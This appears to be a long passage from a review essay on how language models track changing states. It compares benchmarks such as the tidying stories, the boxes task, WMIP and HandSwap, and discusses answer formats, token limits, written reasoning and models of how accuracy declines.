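The claim that models reach human level at 410 million parameters depends on how well people did under this experiment's time limits. Participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to read and answer the question. Drożdż and Heilbron chose these limits to capture ordinary reading and to make it impractical to take notes or ask a chatbot.

People got the question only after the story, which mattered more than the reading limit. They didn't know which object to remember, and apparently they couldn't look back at the story, as a model can. This is a reasonable way to study normal reading, but it gives the models an advantage unrelated to understanding. The reading limit was probably not a serious obstacle, because the level 4 example about Mia has fewer than 60 words.

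Inattention may also have lowered the people's scores. At level 1, they got about one answer in eight wrong in the explicit format, even though the story had just one object and one place and the researchers had already excluded the lowest scorers. Anyone who had read that Dora put a book into the basket could probably track the book, so inattention is a more likely cause of these errors, and it would lower the scores at every level.

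People do much better in other conditions. Getachew and Saparov gave 12 students 50 StorySim questions each, with no stated time limit, and the students averaged 96%. The questions were about characters' beliefs, and the stories were far longer than any about tidying a room. The finding that large models exceed human accuracy therefore applies to people who read a story once and answer from memory. Drożdż and Heilbron go further than this finding supports when they write that such models operate far beyond human cognitive capacity.

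People may also have used a shortcut. If both formats had the same mix of levels and targets, a reader who remembered only the last place named in each story would have answered 14 of the 18 explicit questions correctly (78%), slightly above the human average of 75.3%. At level 4, that reader would have scored 67%, compared with 65.0% for people.

The recency control might not reveal such a habit. In all the level 4 examples, the third object ends up in the same place as the first, so answering with the last place named is right for the first and third objects and wrong only for the second. Comparing people's accuracy for each object would show whether they answered this way.

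Guessing gets half of the implicit questions right, so if people guessed whenever they didn't know, their accuracy of 79.3% would mean that they knew the answer about 59% of the time. A model could match human accuracy by knowing the answer that often and guessing otherwise.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage in some ways. Excluding low scorers raised the human average. Nearly half of the people's questions came from the two easiest levels, compared with 2 of the 11 combinations for models, and the models also had to do level 5. Comparing people and models on the same stories would be fairer and might put some models further ahead.

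Format makes a bigger difference. Models matched human accuracy at 410 million parameters only in the implicit format. In the explicit format, base models were at or below chance, and the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models scored 55.3% with 1 billion parameters, 65.6% with 13 billion and 93.5% with 32 billion. People averaged 75.3%, so by this measure OLMo 2 passed them between 13 and 32 billion parameters.

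Drożdż and Heilbron would argue that having to answer a question hides what a small model knows, and the large effect of instruction tuning supports this view. But the two formats also differ in how easily a model can succeed without tracking, so some of the gap between them may come from the weak false continuations. We can't tell how much from the published scores.

### Is the boxes task too much like running a program?

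Drożdż and Heilbron present their study partly as a correction to the boxes research, which had found tracking only in much larger models trained extensively on code. They see a list of seven numbered boxes followed by a series of moves as closer to a puzzle or a program than to anything people normally read. People would have to work through it step by step, probably with pen and paper, whereas readers of a story update their picture of the scene as they go. A model may therefore fail at the boxes because it can't execute a procedure, not because it can't follow a text. The test's resemblance to code would also explain why training on code seemed so important.

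The argument is plausible, and the human results give it some support. Even short, familiar scenes were not easy for people, so failure on a much longer and more abstract text is weak evidence that a system can't understand language.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of natural wording, because the story test differs from the boxes task in almost every other way. It has at most four places instead of seven, and far fewer operations. A solver has to locate only one object, which it can do from the last sentence about that object. In the boxes task, it has to list the full contents of a box, which may depend on several sentences about different objects. The implicit format also limits the choice to two answers, while the boxes task gives no credit for a list with one object missing. Any of these differences could make a small model look better. A direct test of the argument would give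 Pythia 410M the same choice between two places, but call them "Box 1" and "Box 2" instead of the bag and the drawer.

Other studies have changed the wording while keeping the events the same, with modest effects. Getachew and Saparov had a language model rewrite their template sentences in more natural prose. GPT-4's accuracy dropped noticeably in only one of three settings, and only when certain events were close together. When Sclar and colleagues did something similar, accuracy rose by 12 points to 61%, partly because the rewriting sometimes made characters' thoughts more explicit. Both results are for questions about beliefs, so they may not apply to simple questions about where an object is.

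Real stories bring difficulties that neither kind of template has. Özyurt and colleagues marked 513 character locations in 15 of Hans Christian Andersen's tales and Jane Austen's *Persuasion*. In Andersen's "The Swineherd", a prince works in a room by the pigsty, and later a princess walks "that way". The text never explicitly places her near the pigsty, but a reader knows she is there.

The best of five older models located the character correctly 61.85% of the time in Andersen and 56.06% in Austen. A rule that picked the place named nearest to the character's latest mention scored 55.84% and 46.34%. The rule does well partly because each passage ends just after the text makes the character's location clear, which leaves little to track. People also found the task difficult. When other readers marked the Andersen stories independently, only 52.7% of the annotations matched.

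The tidying stories use everyday words, but they state each object's place as explicitly as the boxes task does, and a model never has to remember a detail for more than a few sentences. Drożdż and Heilbron accept that their results don't extend to comprehension of longer texts, and mention that much larger models are still worse than people at detecting plot holes. A plot hole is a contradiction between two parts of a story, such as a character using a key that she lost several chapters earlier. Accuracy on FlawedFictions, a benchmark of such contradictions, falls sharply as the stories get longer, according to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026). One tracking error in a long story can also lead to others. In an example from *LongProc* (2025), GPT-4o lists the location of a bobby pin step by step, gets it wrong at step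 28 and carries the mistake into later steps.

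## What changes when a model may write out its steps?

When GPT-4o lost track of the bobby pin, it was keeping a written list of locations in which each entry built on the one before. Keeping such a list changes what a model has to do. A model generates its reply one token at a time, and in a direct answer the first token already has to take account of every operation in the text. In the notation used earlier, the model has to get from $S_0$ to $S_n$ before it writes anything. If it writes down the state after each operation, it only ever has to work out

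$$S_i = o_i(S_{i-1}),$$

because it can read $S_{i-1}$ in its own previous line. Rezaee and colleagues describe this as using the context as a form of memory. Tang and colleagues cite findings that it also eases the limit set by a fixed number of layers, since the model goes through all its layers again for each new token.

Writing out the steps can produce large gains, as Llama 3 70B's results on HandSwap showed. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, recount that three models from 2022 went from near chance to between 53% and 85% accuracy on the shuffled-objects task in BIG-Bench Hard once they wrote out their reasoning.

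Models rely on what they have written. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that when intermediate results in a model's written steps were replaced, the final answers often changed to match. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger one record at a time and number each record. In each of 20 runs, he added 10 to the number in one of the model's past replies. Every time, the model continued counting from the wrong number and still hadn't corrected it 16 to 20 steps later. When he put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps.

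### A test with almost no room for notes

Benchmarks differ in how much writing they allow. Minerva, an earlier test in which quantities change, allows 4,096 tokens, enough to write out every operation. Hou and colleagues wanted to know how well models perform without writing out their steps, and how much the rules for answering affect the score.

In the WMIP ("working-memory-inspired probe") test, each item describes three people who start with 5 to 20 points each, then lists gains, losses and transfers. The model must give one person's final total. In one example, Leo starts with 15 points, James with 18 and Carol with 15. Carol gives 2 points to Leo, who then loses 2 and later 3 more. Leo's total goes from 15 to 17, back to 15, and finally to 12.

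The 60 core items have three, five or seven updates. The model must answer with only the final number, within 16 tokens, and a reply with more than one integer gets no credit. According to the prompt, the model can't refer back to the initial state, but the whole text stays visible to it. Hou and colleagues left out core items in which the target's total never changes or ends where it began, so a stateless baseline would score zero. That rule doesn't block every shortcut. In Leo's case, the first two changes cancel out, so a solver who applied only the last one to his initial total would also get 12.

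Hou and colleagues tested 18 models, ranging from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with any separate reasoning mode turned off. The models got 84.9% of single-step arithmetic questions right but 31.7% of the core items, and every model did worse on the core items. GPT-5.2 did best, with 56 of 60.

Separate sets of items had up to 100 updates. Accuracy fell from 44.4% at three updates to 0.8% at 100, and from 50 updates on, no model got more than 2 of 20 right. The answer format didn't cause most of these failures, since 329 of the 360 replies at 100 updates contained exactly one number, and 326 of those numbers were wrong.

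### Token limit or instructions?

The models then answered the same 60 core items under other conditions. The large-budget condition keeps the original prompt, which asks for only the final number, but raises the output limit from 16 to 512 tokens. The written-steps condition also allows 512 tokens, but asks the model to think step by step and put its answer on the last line. Comparing the two shows the effect of the changed instructions when the model has room to write. Another condition keeps the 16-token limit but rewords the instructions and tells the model that it is a precise arithmetic assistant.

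| Condition | Token limit | Replies that hit the limit | Correct, if a reply may contain only one number | Correct, judged by the last number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 16 | 217 | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Reworded instructions | 16 | 80 | 39.8% | 41.6% |
| Large budget | 512 | 0 | 31.7% | 50.9% |
| Written steps | 512 | 4 | 0.2% | 88.0% |

Each row covers 1,080 replies. When replies were scored by their last number, the larger budget added 195 correct answers, and asking for written steps added another 400. Hou and colleagues conclude that the instructions mattered more than the budget.

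The results for individual models suggest a simpler description. The next table shows how many of 60 answers were correct. Scoring used the only number in each answer in the core condition and the last number in each answer in the other two.

| Model | Core | Core replies that hit the limit | Large budget | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 0 | 56 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 1 | 35 | 60 |
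| Falcon3 7B | 17 | 0 | 17 | 60 |
| Granite 4.0 350M | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Falcon3 3B | 2 | 54 | 55 | 59 |

Four models (the last three in the table and Qwen3 4B) account for 191 of the 195 answers that the larger budget added. These models were already writing more than a number under the smaller limit, and 512 tokens gave them room to finish. The other 14 mostly gave a bare number, as the prompt told them to, so the extra room made little difference until the instructions changed. In both groups, accuracy seems to have risen when the models wrote out their steps. The token limit alone therefore doesn't determine whether a benchmark tests written reasoning or fairly tests direct answering.

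Of the 130 answers that were still wrong with written steps, 120 came from the three smallest models. Twelve of the 18 models got every item right. The written-steps condition is therefore too easy to separate most models on items with three to seven updates, and Hou and colleagues didn't run it on the longer items.

### Wrong numbers and unusable replies

Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently scored zero because it wrote out its working despite the instruction not to, and the 16-token limit stopped it before it reached an answer. With the same prompt and a higher limit, the last number in its reply was right all 60 times, but every reply also contained other numbers. The zero reflects a failure to follow instructions, which matters to a developer whose program expects a single number. It doesn't measure whether Sonnet can track points without notes, because Sonnet never tried to.

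Across all 18 models, 225 core replies failed because they didn't contain exactly one integer, and 513 failed because their one integer was wrong, so about 70% of the failures were wrong numbers. Without the four models that usually hit the limit, core accuracy rises only to 38.7%, compared with 86.7% on single-step arithmetic. Models therefore do worse with several updates than with one, although the headline figures also include format failures.

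Wording also affects the score. Hou and colleagues wrote 30 other items in five styles, all with the 16-token limit. Sonnet 4.5 got 27 right in a casual style but none in the original style, because every reply in the original style hit the limit. The rankings of the 18 models also differed somewhat between styles, with an average rank correlation of 0.674 between pairs of styles (1 would mean identical rankings). A ranking based on one wording partly reflects which models answer that wording briefly.

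The same problem complicates the items that ask about several people at once. These items list 12 people and ask for the totals of one, two or four of them. Each person asked about has two updates. In a matched control, those updates apply to other people, so the correct answers are the initial totals.

| People asked about | Two updates each | No updates (control) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 37.8% |
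| 2 | 25.3% | 49.7% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 51.7% |

In every row, tracking was harder than reading off an unchanged total, but accuracy on the controls was surprisingly low for a task that requires only copying. Most of the control errors came from replies that hit the limit. But when the question concerned one person, the nine models that Hou and colleagues ran on their own machines gave a single number in 95 control replies, and 86 of those numbers were wrong, although nothing had happened to that person. A model that ignored every update would have done far better. The rows aren't directly comparable, because questions about more people also involved more operations and slightly different wording.

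Hou and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Llama 3.3 70B, which got 4 of 60 items right when the totals changed and 53 of 60 when they didn't. Their appendix lists how many replies had the required number of integers, and these counts imply that at least 37 of the model's 56 failures on changed totals were format errors, which weakens the example. Cohere's Command A is a cleaner case because all its replies had the right format. It got all 60 items with unchanged totals right, but only 37 of the 60 with changed totals. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 got every item of both kinds right.

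### Tracking or mental arithmetic?

If the target starts with $v_0$ points and the changes to that person are $\delta_1$ to $\delta_m$, the answer to a core item is

$$v_0 + \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_m.$$

The order of the changes doesn't matter. Neither do other people's totals, since a line such as "Carol gives 2 points to Leo" states the amount. A solver can pick out the lines that name Leo and add up the numbers. But in a chain of swaps, the solver has to know what the other person was holding at the time.

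WMIP tests an undemanding form of tracking. Lee notes that the theoretical limit on transformers doesn't apply to StateBench's running additions. The same is true of WMIP's sums, so its low scores don't confirm that limit.

Adding several numbers without writing out the steps is itself also hard for language models. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) traces the difficulty to carrying. A model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to anticipate any carry from the digits to the right. The three models studied seem to look only one digit ahead, which fails more often as the list of numbers grows. A typical WMIP item with 100 updates changes the target about 45 times, so accuracy would probably have collapsed even if the prompt had only listed the numbers to add.

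Hou and colleagues didn't include that comparison. Their arithmetic questions have only one update, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from adding several numbers and how much from finding the right ones in a text about three people. Asking models to compute "15 + 2 − 2 − 3" as well as answer the question about Leo would separate the two.

Some of their other results suggest that arithmetic isn't the only difficulty. Accuracy was 52.4% on core items with one update to the target, which need a single addition or subtraction, compared with 84.9% on single-step arithmetic. Unusable replies explain part of that difference, and the other people's updates probably explain some of it too.

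Another set of items asks for a person's total partway through the text, after its first, second or third change. Each change moves the total one point in the same direction, so the hardest sum adds three ones. Average accuracy still fell from 53.3% after the first change to 36.4% after the second and 30.0% after the third. Falcon3 10B fell from 18 of 20 correct to 16 and then 8. It always replied with a single number, so format can't explain the drop, and it must have had trouble finding or counting the relevant changes. When asked for the second total, the models wrongly gave the first total 47 times and the final total 19 times.

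Accuracy was 90.0% on overwriting items, in which an operation directly assigned someone a color, location or status. It was about 64% on items about sets of permissions and inventories, and 34.1% on items about meeting counts that went up or down by one. This pattern fits the idea that combining changes is harder than finding the latest one, even when the arithmetic is trivial. The evidence is only suggestive, because the items also differ in answer type and some differ in token limit, and a guess at a color that appears in the text will sometimes be right.

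### The link with function calling

A model that uses software tools has to call functions with the right inputs, often over several turns in which earlier calls have changed something. Hou and colleagues compared their scores with the December 2025 results of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public ranking of this ability. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Ignoring ties, it is

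$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders.

| WMIP score | Overall leaderboard score | Multi-turn tasks | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core items | 0.449 | 0.417 | 0.449 |
| Single-step arithmetic | 0.716 | 0.740 | 0.687 |
| Items whose updates cancel out | 0.270 | 0.290 | 0.296 |
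| Core items with written steps | 0.633 | 0.626 | 0.719 |

A value of 0.449 means that the two rankings agree on roughly 72% of pairs. The association is positive, but the 95% interval for the overall score runs from 0.04 to 0.84, and single-step arithmetic, which involves almost no tracking, has a higher estimate. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the association is therefore not specific to state tracking. The correlation may show only that strong models tend to do better than weak ones on most tests.

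Format also affects this comparison. Without the four models that usually hit the limit, the core items correlate slightly more strongly than arithmetic does, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The high correlations for written steps come mostly from the gap between the few weakest models and the rest, since 12 of the 18 models tie at a perfect score.

### Written reasoning over long sequences

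Seven updates are few for models that can write thousands of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many values such models could add while keeping a running sum. The prompt assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words, then listed words whose values the model had to add. The score was the longest list length at which the model was right at least 80% of the time.

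When the models had to answer directly, even very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Like the WMIP items, these are sums that don't depend on order, and Sinha and colleagues point out that a model could in theory work on separate parts of the list in parallel. The results show how much further models can keep a running total with written reasoning, but not whether it also helps them track swaps.

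Writing down each state didn't make older models reliable. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without built-in reasoning. In one task, seven variables each hold a different digit, and the text repeatedly shifts and changes these digits. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five on this task, got 98% right after five operations and 55% after 50. Across all three of the benchmark's tasks, 14.5% of correct final answers followed an incorrect written step.

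Reports on models trained to reason seem to conflict. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found that 12 models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5, fell below 50% accuracy on puzzles that needed between 19 and 31 moves, even with written reasoning. They attribute this largely to the transformer architecture. In Lee's tests, however, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other 2026 models followed 1,000 swaps without a mistake.

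Lee's documents listed the moves, whereas Guo and colleagues gave models a starting arrangement and a goal and asked them to find a series of exchanges that leads from one to the other. A model can fail at this by choosing bad moves, even if it tracks the effect of every move perfectly. Guo and colleagues also ran the reasoning models at medium effort, a setting that limits how much they reason, and describe those models' results as lower bounds.

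The effort setting can greatly affect a model's score. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. On the hardest questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and 77.8% at the highest setting. Most of these questions also require searching through possible sequences of moves, so they don't measure tracking alone. Still, the gap between the two scores shows that a low score at medium effort is poor evidence of a fixed limit.

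Even with reasoning turned on, models can make mistakes when a state changes. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests how well a model simulates an environment's response to an action. Seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the correct resulting state 99% to 100% of the time when nothing changed, but only 19% to 25% when something did. A simulator may also have to work out what an action does, so some of these errors may not be tracking failures.

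*Debugging code world models* (2026) examines where long written records go wrong, using a model trained to write out the full state of a program at every step. On permutations of five items, the model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mostly because it miscopied the next command, for example by writing a swap that wasn't in the program. When the researchers supplied the correct commands, it was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

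*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) includes a version of its test in which the model does no arithmetic. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code through 64 rounds of calculation. Software tools did the calculations, and the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from one tool call to the next, over 196 calls. It produced the right code in 21 of the 34 runs it finished with one provider. Another 71 runs, some of which the researchers aborted during development, never produced a code. The tools were always right, so each wrong code came from the model passing on a wrong number.

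Success collapsed when the provider's software removed the model's earlier reasoning before each new call. Putting the same text back as part of the model's ordinary replies didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Many services discard a model's reasoning between turns, so results on a multi-turn benchmark may depend on that software setting as much as on the model.

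## How does accuracy fall as operations and entities are added?

Accuracy usually falls as a text describes more changes. How steeply it falls depends on which changes researchers count, and some published curves would slope downwards even if tracking did not get harder.

### Two ways to count operations

Suppose a text describes seven boxes, putting, removing and moving are equally likely, and every box is equally likely to be involved. Putting and removing each change one box and moving changes two, so an operation changes the target box with probability 4/21. The probability that the target box is unchanged after $k$ operations is $(17/21)^k$.

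The last column of the table below describes a hypothetical model that is right about every untouched box and about 60% of the changed ones, regardless of how many times they changed.

| Operations in the text | Target still untouched | Score of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | 53% | 81% |
| 5 | 35% | 74% |
| 12 | 8% | 63% |

The imaginary model's accuracy falls 29 points between one operation and 12 only because fewer of the questions are trivial. The model is equally accurate on slightly and heavily changed boxes, so if its accuracy were plotted against the number of operations on the target box, it would drop once, from 100% to 60%, and then stay level.

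A single overall score doesn't show either pattern. If a dataset asks about every box after each of 0 to 12 operations, as Kim and Schuster's does, the imaginary model averages 75% and the stateless baseline about 38%. A model that is perfect on short texts and useless on long ones could also average 75%. On HandSwap, when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning, Llama 3 70B is perfect up to one swap and no better than the stateless baseline from three swaps on. Its average over zero to ten swaps is 47%, compared with 40% for the baseline, which looks like slight ability at every length.

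Counting only operations on the target keeps the trivial questions separate, but text length still varies. Under the assumptions above, texts with one operation on the target have about six operations in total, and texts with seven have about eleven. A decline in accuracy as operations on the target increase can therefore come partly from the extra sentences about other boxes.

Neither count measures how much the changes depend on each other. In an example from Fagnou and colleagues, Box A contains an apple and Box B is empty. The contents of A go into B, a book goes into A, and then the contents of B go back into A. All three operations affect Box A, but the longest chain of dependent changes has only two steps, because a solver can add the book without knowing where the apple went.

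Fagnou and colleagues argue that this chain determines how many layers a transformer needs. They assume that one layer can connect a state only to the states it directly depends on, which means that each further layer can at most double the length of chain covered. For a longest chain of $d$ links, the minimum number of layers is then

$$L_{\min} = \lceil \log_2(d+1) \rceil.$$

The total number of operations doesn't appear in the formula. In a test of the formula, small transformers were trained to follow chains of references up to 15 links long, for which it predicts four layers. Accuracy was 49.9% with one layer, 90.9% with three, 98.5% with four and 100% with five. The result supports the prediction for networks trained on one task, but large pretrained models have far more layers than the short chains in most benchmarks require.

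### A simple formula for the decline

The simplest model of decline assumes that a solver handles each operation correctly with probability $q$ and can only guess after its first mistake. If a guess is right with probability $c$, accuracy after $k$ operations is

$$A(k) = q^k + (1 - q^k)\,c = c + (1-c)\,q^k.$$

Small differences in $q$ greatly change how fast accuracy falls toward chance. The margin above chance halves after about seven operations if $q$ is 0.9, and after about 69 if $q$ is 0.99.

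HandSwap offers three possible answers, so $c$ is 1/3. Llama 3 70B scored 0.58 after two swaps in the results of Rezaee and colleagues, which gives

$$q = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 - 1/3}{2/3}} \approx 0.61.$$

Mixtral, an older model, scored 0.66 after one swap, which gives a $q$ of 0.49. The table compares the formula's predictions with the two models' scores when they were not asked to reason.

| Swaps | Llama 3 70B, predicted | Llama 3 70B, observed | Mixtral, predicted | Mixtral, observed |
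|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.66 (fitted) | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.58 (fitted) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The formula fails for Llama. Each score covers 50 questions, so the gap at three swaps could be chance. The gap at one swap almost certainly isn't, because a model with a true accuracy of 0.74 would get all 50 right less than once in a million attempts.

Llama's accuracy drops suddenly because some two-swap questions require both swaps and others don't. Both are needed only if the target took part in the second swap and its partner in that swap had also taken part in the first. Each condition has probability 2/3, so both swaps matter in four questions out of nine. The last-partner rule described earlier gets those four wrong and the other five right, which is why its score is so close to Llama's. Llama's success rate thus seems to be near 1 when one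 swap matters and near 0 when two do, which no constant $q$ can describe.

The formula fits Mixtral's scores within two points, but Mixtral may not have worked through the swaps one at a time. If it followed the last-partner rule on about half of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would score about 0.66, 0.44 and 0.37. Fifty questions per data point are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

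Accuracy falls more steadily on WMIP, the test in which people gain and lose points, than on HandSwap. Hou and colleagues report accuracy on its core items of 52.4%, 32.2% and 21.5% with one, two and three updates to the target, and 18.2% with four or more. Accuracy with two updates is 61% of accuracy with one, and accuracy with three is 67% of accuracy with two. Some of the difference between the tests is expected, because WMIP's updates don't depend on one another as swaps do.

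However, the steady decline in the WMIP figures may not describe any individual model. The figures pool 18 models whose scores ranged from 0 to 56 out of 60, and the average would fall smoothly even if each model's accuracy dropped sharply at a different point. The items that ask about several people suggest that success is concentrated in a few models. When a question asked about one person, 28.6% of answers were right. If every model had that chance of getting each person right, independently of the others, questions about four people would have all four totals right only 0.7% of the time. The observed figure was 23.3%, because three models got nearly everything right while several others rarely gave a usable answer.

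### The boxes task, operation by operation

Results for individual models are available for Tang and colleagues' reworded boxes task. The first table gives the percentage of answers that CodeLlama-13B got exactly right, by number of operations on the target. "Continuation" means that the model continued the text without instructions or examples.

| Operations on the target | Continuation | Continuation, without empty boxes | Instruction | Two examples with one box | Two examples with all boxes |
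|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 31.6 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 32.7 | 12.3 | 37.6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 9.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 16.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

The second table does the same for Llama-3.1-70B. Its last column uses the decline formula with $c = 0$ and $q = 0.915$, where $q$ is set by Llama's score after one operation.

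| Operations on the target | Continuation | Instruction | Two examples with one box | Two examples with all boxes | Decline formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8 | 75.2 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 56.3 | 42.0 | 73.7 | 78.6 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 26.5 | 60.3 | 72.0 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 43.3 | 39.2 | 65.5 | 73.3 | 70.1 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 43.1 | 69.4 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 37.9 | 67.4 | 76.8 | 58.7 |
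| 7 | 26.4 | 33.3 | 57.3 | 55.3 | 53.7 |

When the examples list all the boxes, Llama's accuracy fits the formula fairly well except at six operations. It doesn't collapse at the second operation the way Llama 3 70B's does on swaps. Every operation in this dataset names the objects it moves, so each one adds another chance to miss something but doesn't make the earlier ones harder to use.

On the continuation scores, by contrast, both models do better after two, four and six operations than after one, three, five and seven. Llama is almost twice as accurate after two operations as after one. Tracking two changes can't be easier than tracking one, so something else must vary with the number of operations.

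A likely cause is the number of objects in the answer. The dataset's settings imply that roughly three quarters of the boxes start with exactly one object. If each operation moves one object, such a box holds none or two after one operation, and one or three after two. So the answer can be a single object only after an even number of operations, and a single object is a model's most natural continuation of "contains the". In a related test with a single put operation, the first object CodeLlama named was correct 91% of the time, but its complete answers were right only about 19% of the time. It usually gave either the original contents or the new ones and rarely combined them.

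Empty boxes cause many of the other errors. Tang and colleagues attribute a large portion of CodeLlama's mistakes to its inability to answer "nothing", and its two sets of continuation scores allow a rough estimate of how large. If CodeLlama gets every empty box wrong, the share of boxes that are empty is

$$s = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{all}}}{A_{\text{non-empty}}},$$

and dividing $s$ by the overall error rate gives the share of errors that involve empty boxes.

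| Operations on the target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes that are empty | 60% | 19% | 48% | 28% | 39% | 26% | 42% |
| Errors that involve an empty box | 63% | 25% | 51% | 31% | 41% | 28% | 42% |

The estimated share of empty boxes alternates as the explanation predicts. CodeLlama still gets 87% of the answers wrong after one operation when empty boxes are excluded, so they are not the only source of its errors.

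Llama's scores alternate the other way when it gets an instruction but no examples, and are higher after one and three operations than after two and four. The instruction may have made it more likely to say that a box is empty or to list two objects. In either case, accuracy by number of operations on the target doesn't isolate the difficulty of tracking unless the answers also have the same number of objects at every operation count.

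### Three ways to count entities

Questions can differ in how many entities are present, how many change, and how many are asked about. For example, 12 people might be in a room, five of them change seats, and the question asks where two of them are sitting. Most benchmarks vary at least two of these numbers at once. In the shuffled-objects task, a larger group also comes with more swaps and more possible answers.

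Rezaee and colleagues increased the number of people on LinearWorld's line from the usual three to five without adding operations. They expected this to make the task harder, because five people can stand in 120 orders and three in only six, but accuracy didn't drop. They suggest that with more people, swaps more often leave the relative positions of the two people in the question unchanged, so a model can answer from the initial description.

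To test this, they made versions in which every question is about a pair whose order differs from the initial order. In another variant, they replaced the swaps with numeric moves, such as "Entity A moves 5 units to the left", and again asked only about changed pairs. The next table shows average accuracy over one to ten operations, calculated from their published figures. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

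| System | Swaps, any pair: 3 people | 5 people | Swaps, changed pairs: 3 people | 5 people | Moves by a number: 3 people | 5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48% | 50% | 49% | 48% | 74% | 63% |
| Mixtral, asked for reasoning | 52% | 59% | 57% | 53% | 83% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 69% | 51% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3 70B, asked for reasoning | 82% | 93% | 85% | 91% | 96% | 98% |
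| GPT-4o | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

With five people, restricting the questions to pairs whose order had changed lowered Llama's accuracy from 69% to 57% when it wasn't asked for reasoning. Much of its apparent advantage with five people therefore came from pairs that were still in their original order.

That can't be the whole explanation. If all swaps are equally likely, one swap reverses 30% of the pairs among five people and 56% among three. With five people, the stateless baseline would score 70% after one swap but 51% after five. From five swaps on, Llama still averaged 66% with five people and 57% with three. It also did slightly better on changed pairs with five people than with three. A second reason may be that, for the same number of swaps, adding people gives each person fewer changes to follow. Each person takes part in two fifths of the swaps when there are five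 people and two thirds when there are three.

On questions about changed pairs, the right answer is always the reverse of the initial order, so a solver could score 100% just by reversing that order. The models had no obvious way to learn this shortcut from one solved example, but a model trained on many such questions could.

Moves by a number were much easier than swaps for every model except GPT-4o, which was already near the maximum score. Rezaee and colleagues found in the replies that models often added up one person's moves separately, as in 5 + 3 − 2. This doesn't work for swaps, because each person's new position depends on where the other is standing. A model can also make an arithmetic error and still answer the left-or-right question correctly. For example, if A is at 19 and B at −5, a model that puts A at 12 still gives the right answer. A mistake in a series of swaps is more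 likely to make the answer wrong, as the decline formula assumes.

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) separates the three counts most clearly, using a task in which each update overwrites the last. Models read a stream of updates to categories such as "visual art" and "tools", then had to give the latest value for each category they were asked about. The value of "visual art", for example, might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat.

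One experiment increased the number of categories from 1 to 46 while keeping the number of updates to each category at 125 or 350. The models had to report on every category, so the number of categories present, the number updated and the number asked about all rose together. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of categories, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

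In another experiment, the stream always contained 46 categories, and only the number asked about varied. Accuracy fell in almost the same way, although the length of the text stayed constant. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was close to 100% when it was asked about two categories and below 5% when it was asked about all 46.

When the models were asked about five categories with 125 updates each, the stream had 625 updates in the first experiment and 5,750 in the second, which included 41 additional categories. The additional categories made only a minor difference to accuracy. In this task, then, the number of entities asked about affected accuracy far more than the number present or changed. One reason could be that the prompt named the relevant categories before the stream began, so the models knew from the start which updates they could ignore. Asking about more categories also gives a model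 more opportunities to make mistakes while writing its answer.

The order of the updates also affected the shape of the decline. When updates to different categories were mixed together, accuracy fell gradually as the number of updates per category rose. When all the updates to one category came before those to the next, accuracy stayed near perfect up to a threshold that differed between models, then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Both versions had the same number of entities and the same number of operations on each, so a curve from one ordering doesn't predict accuracy with another.

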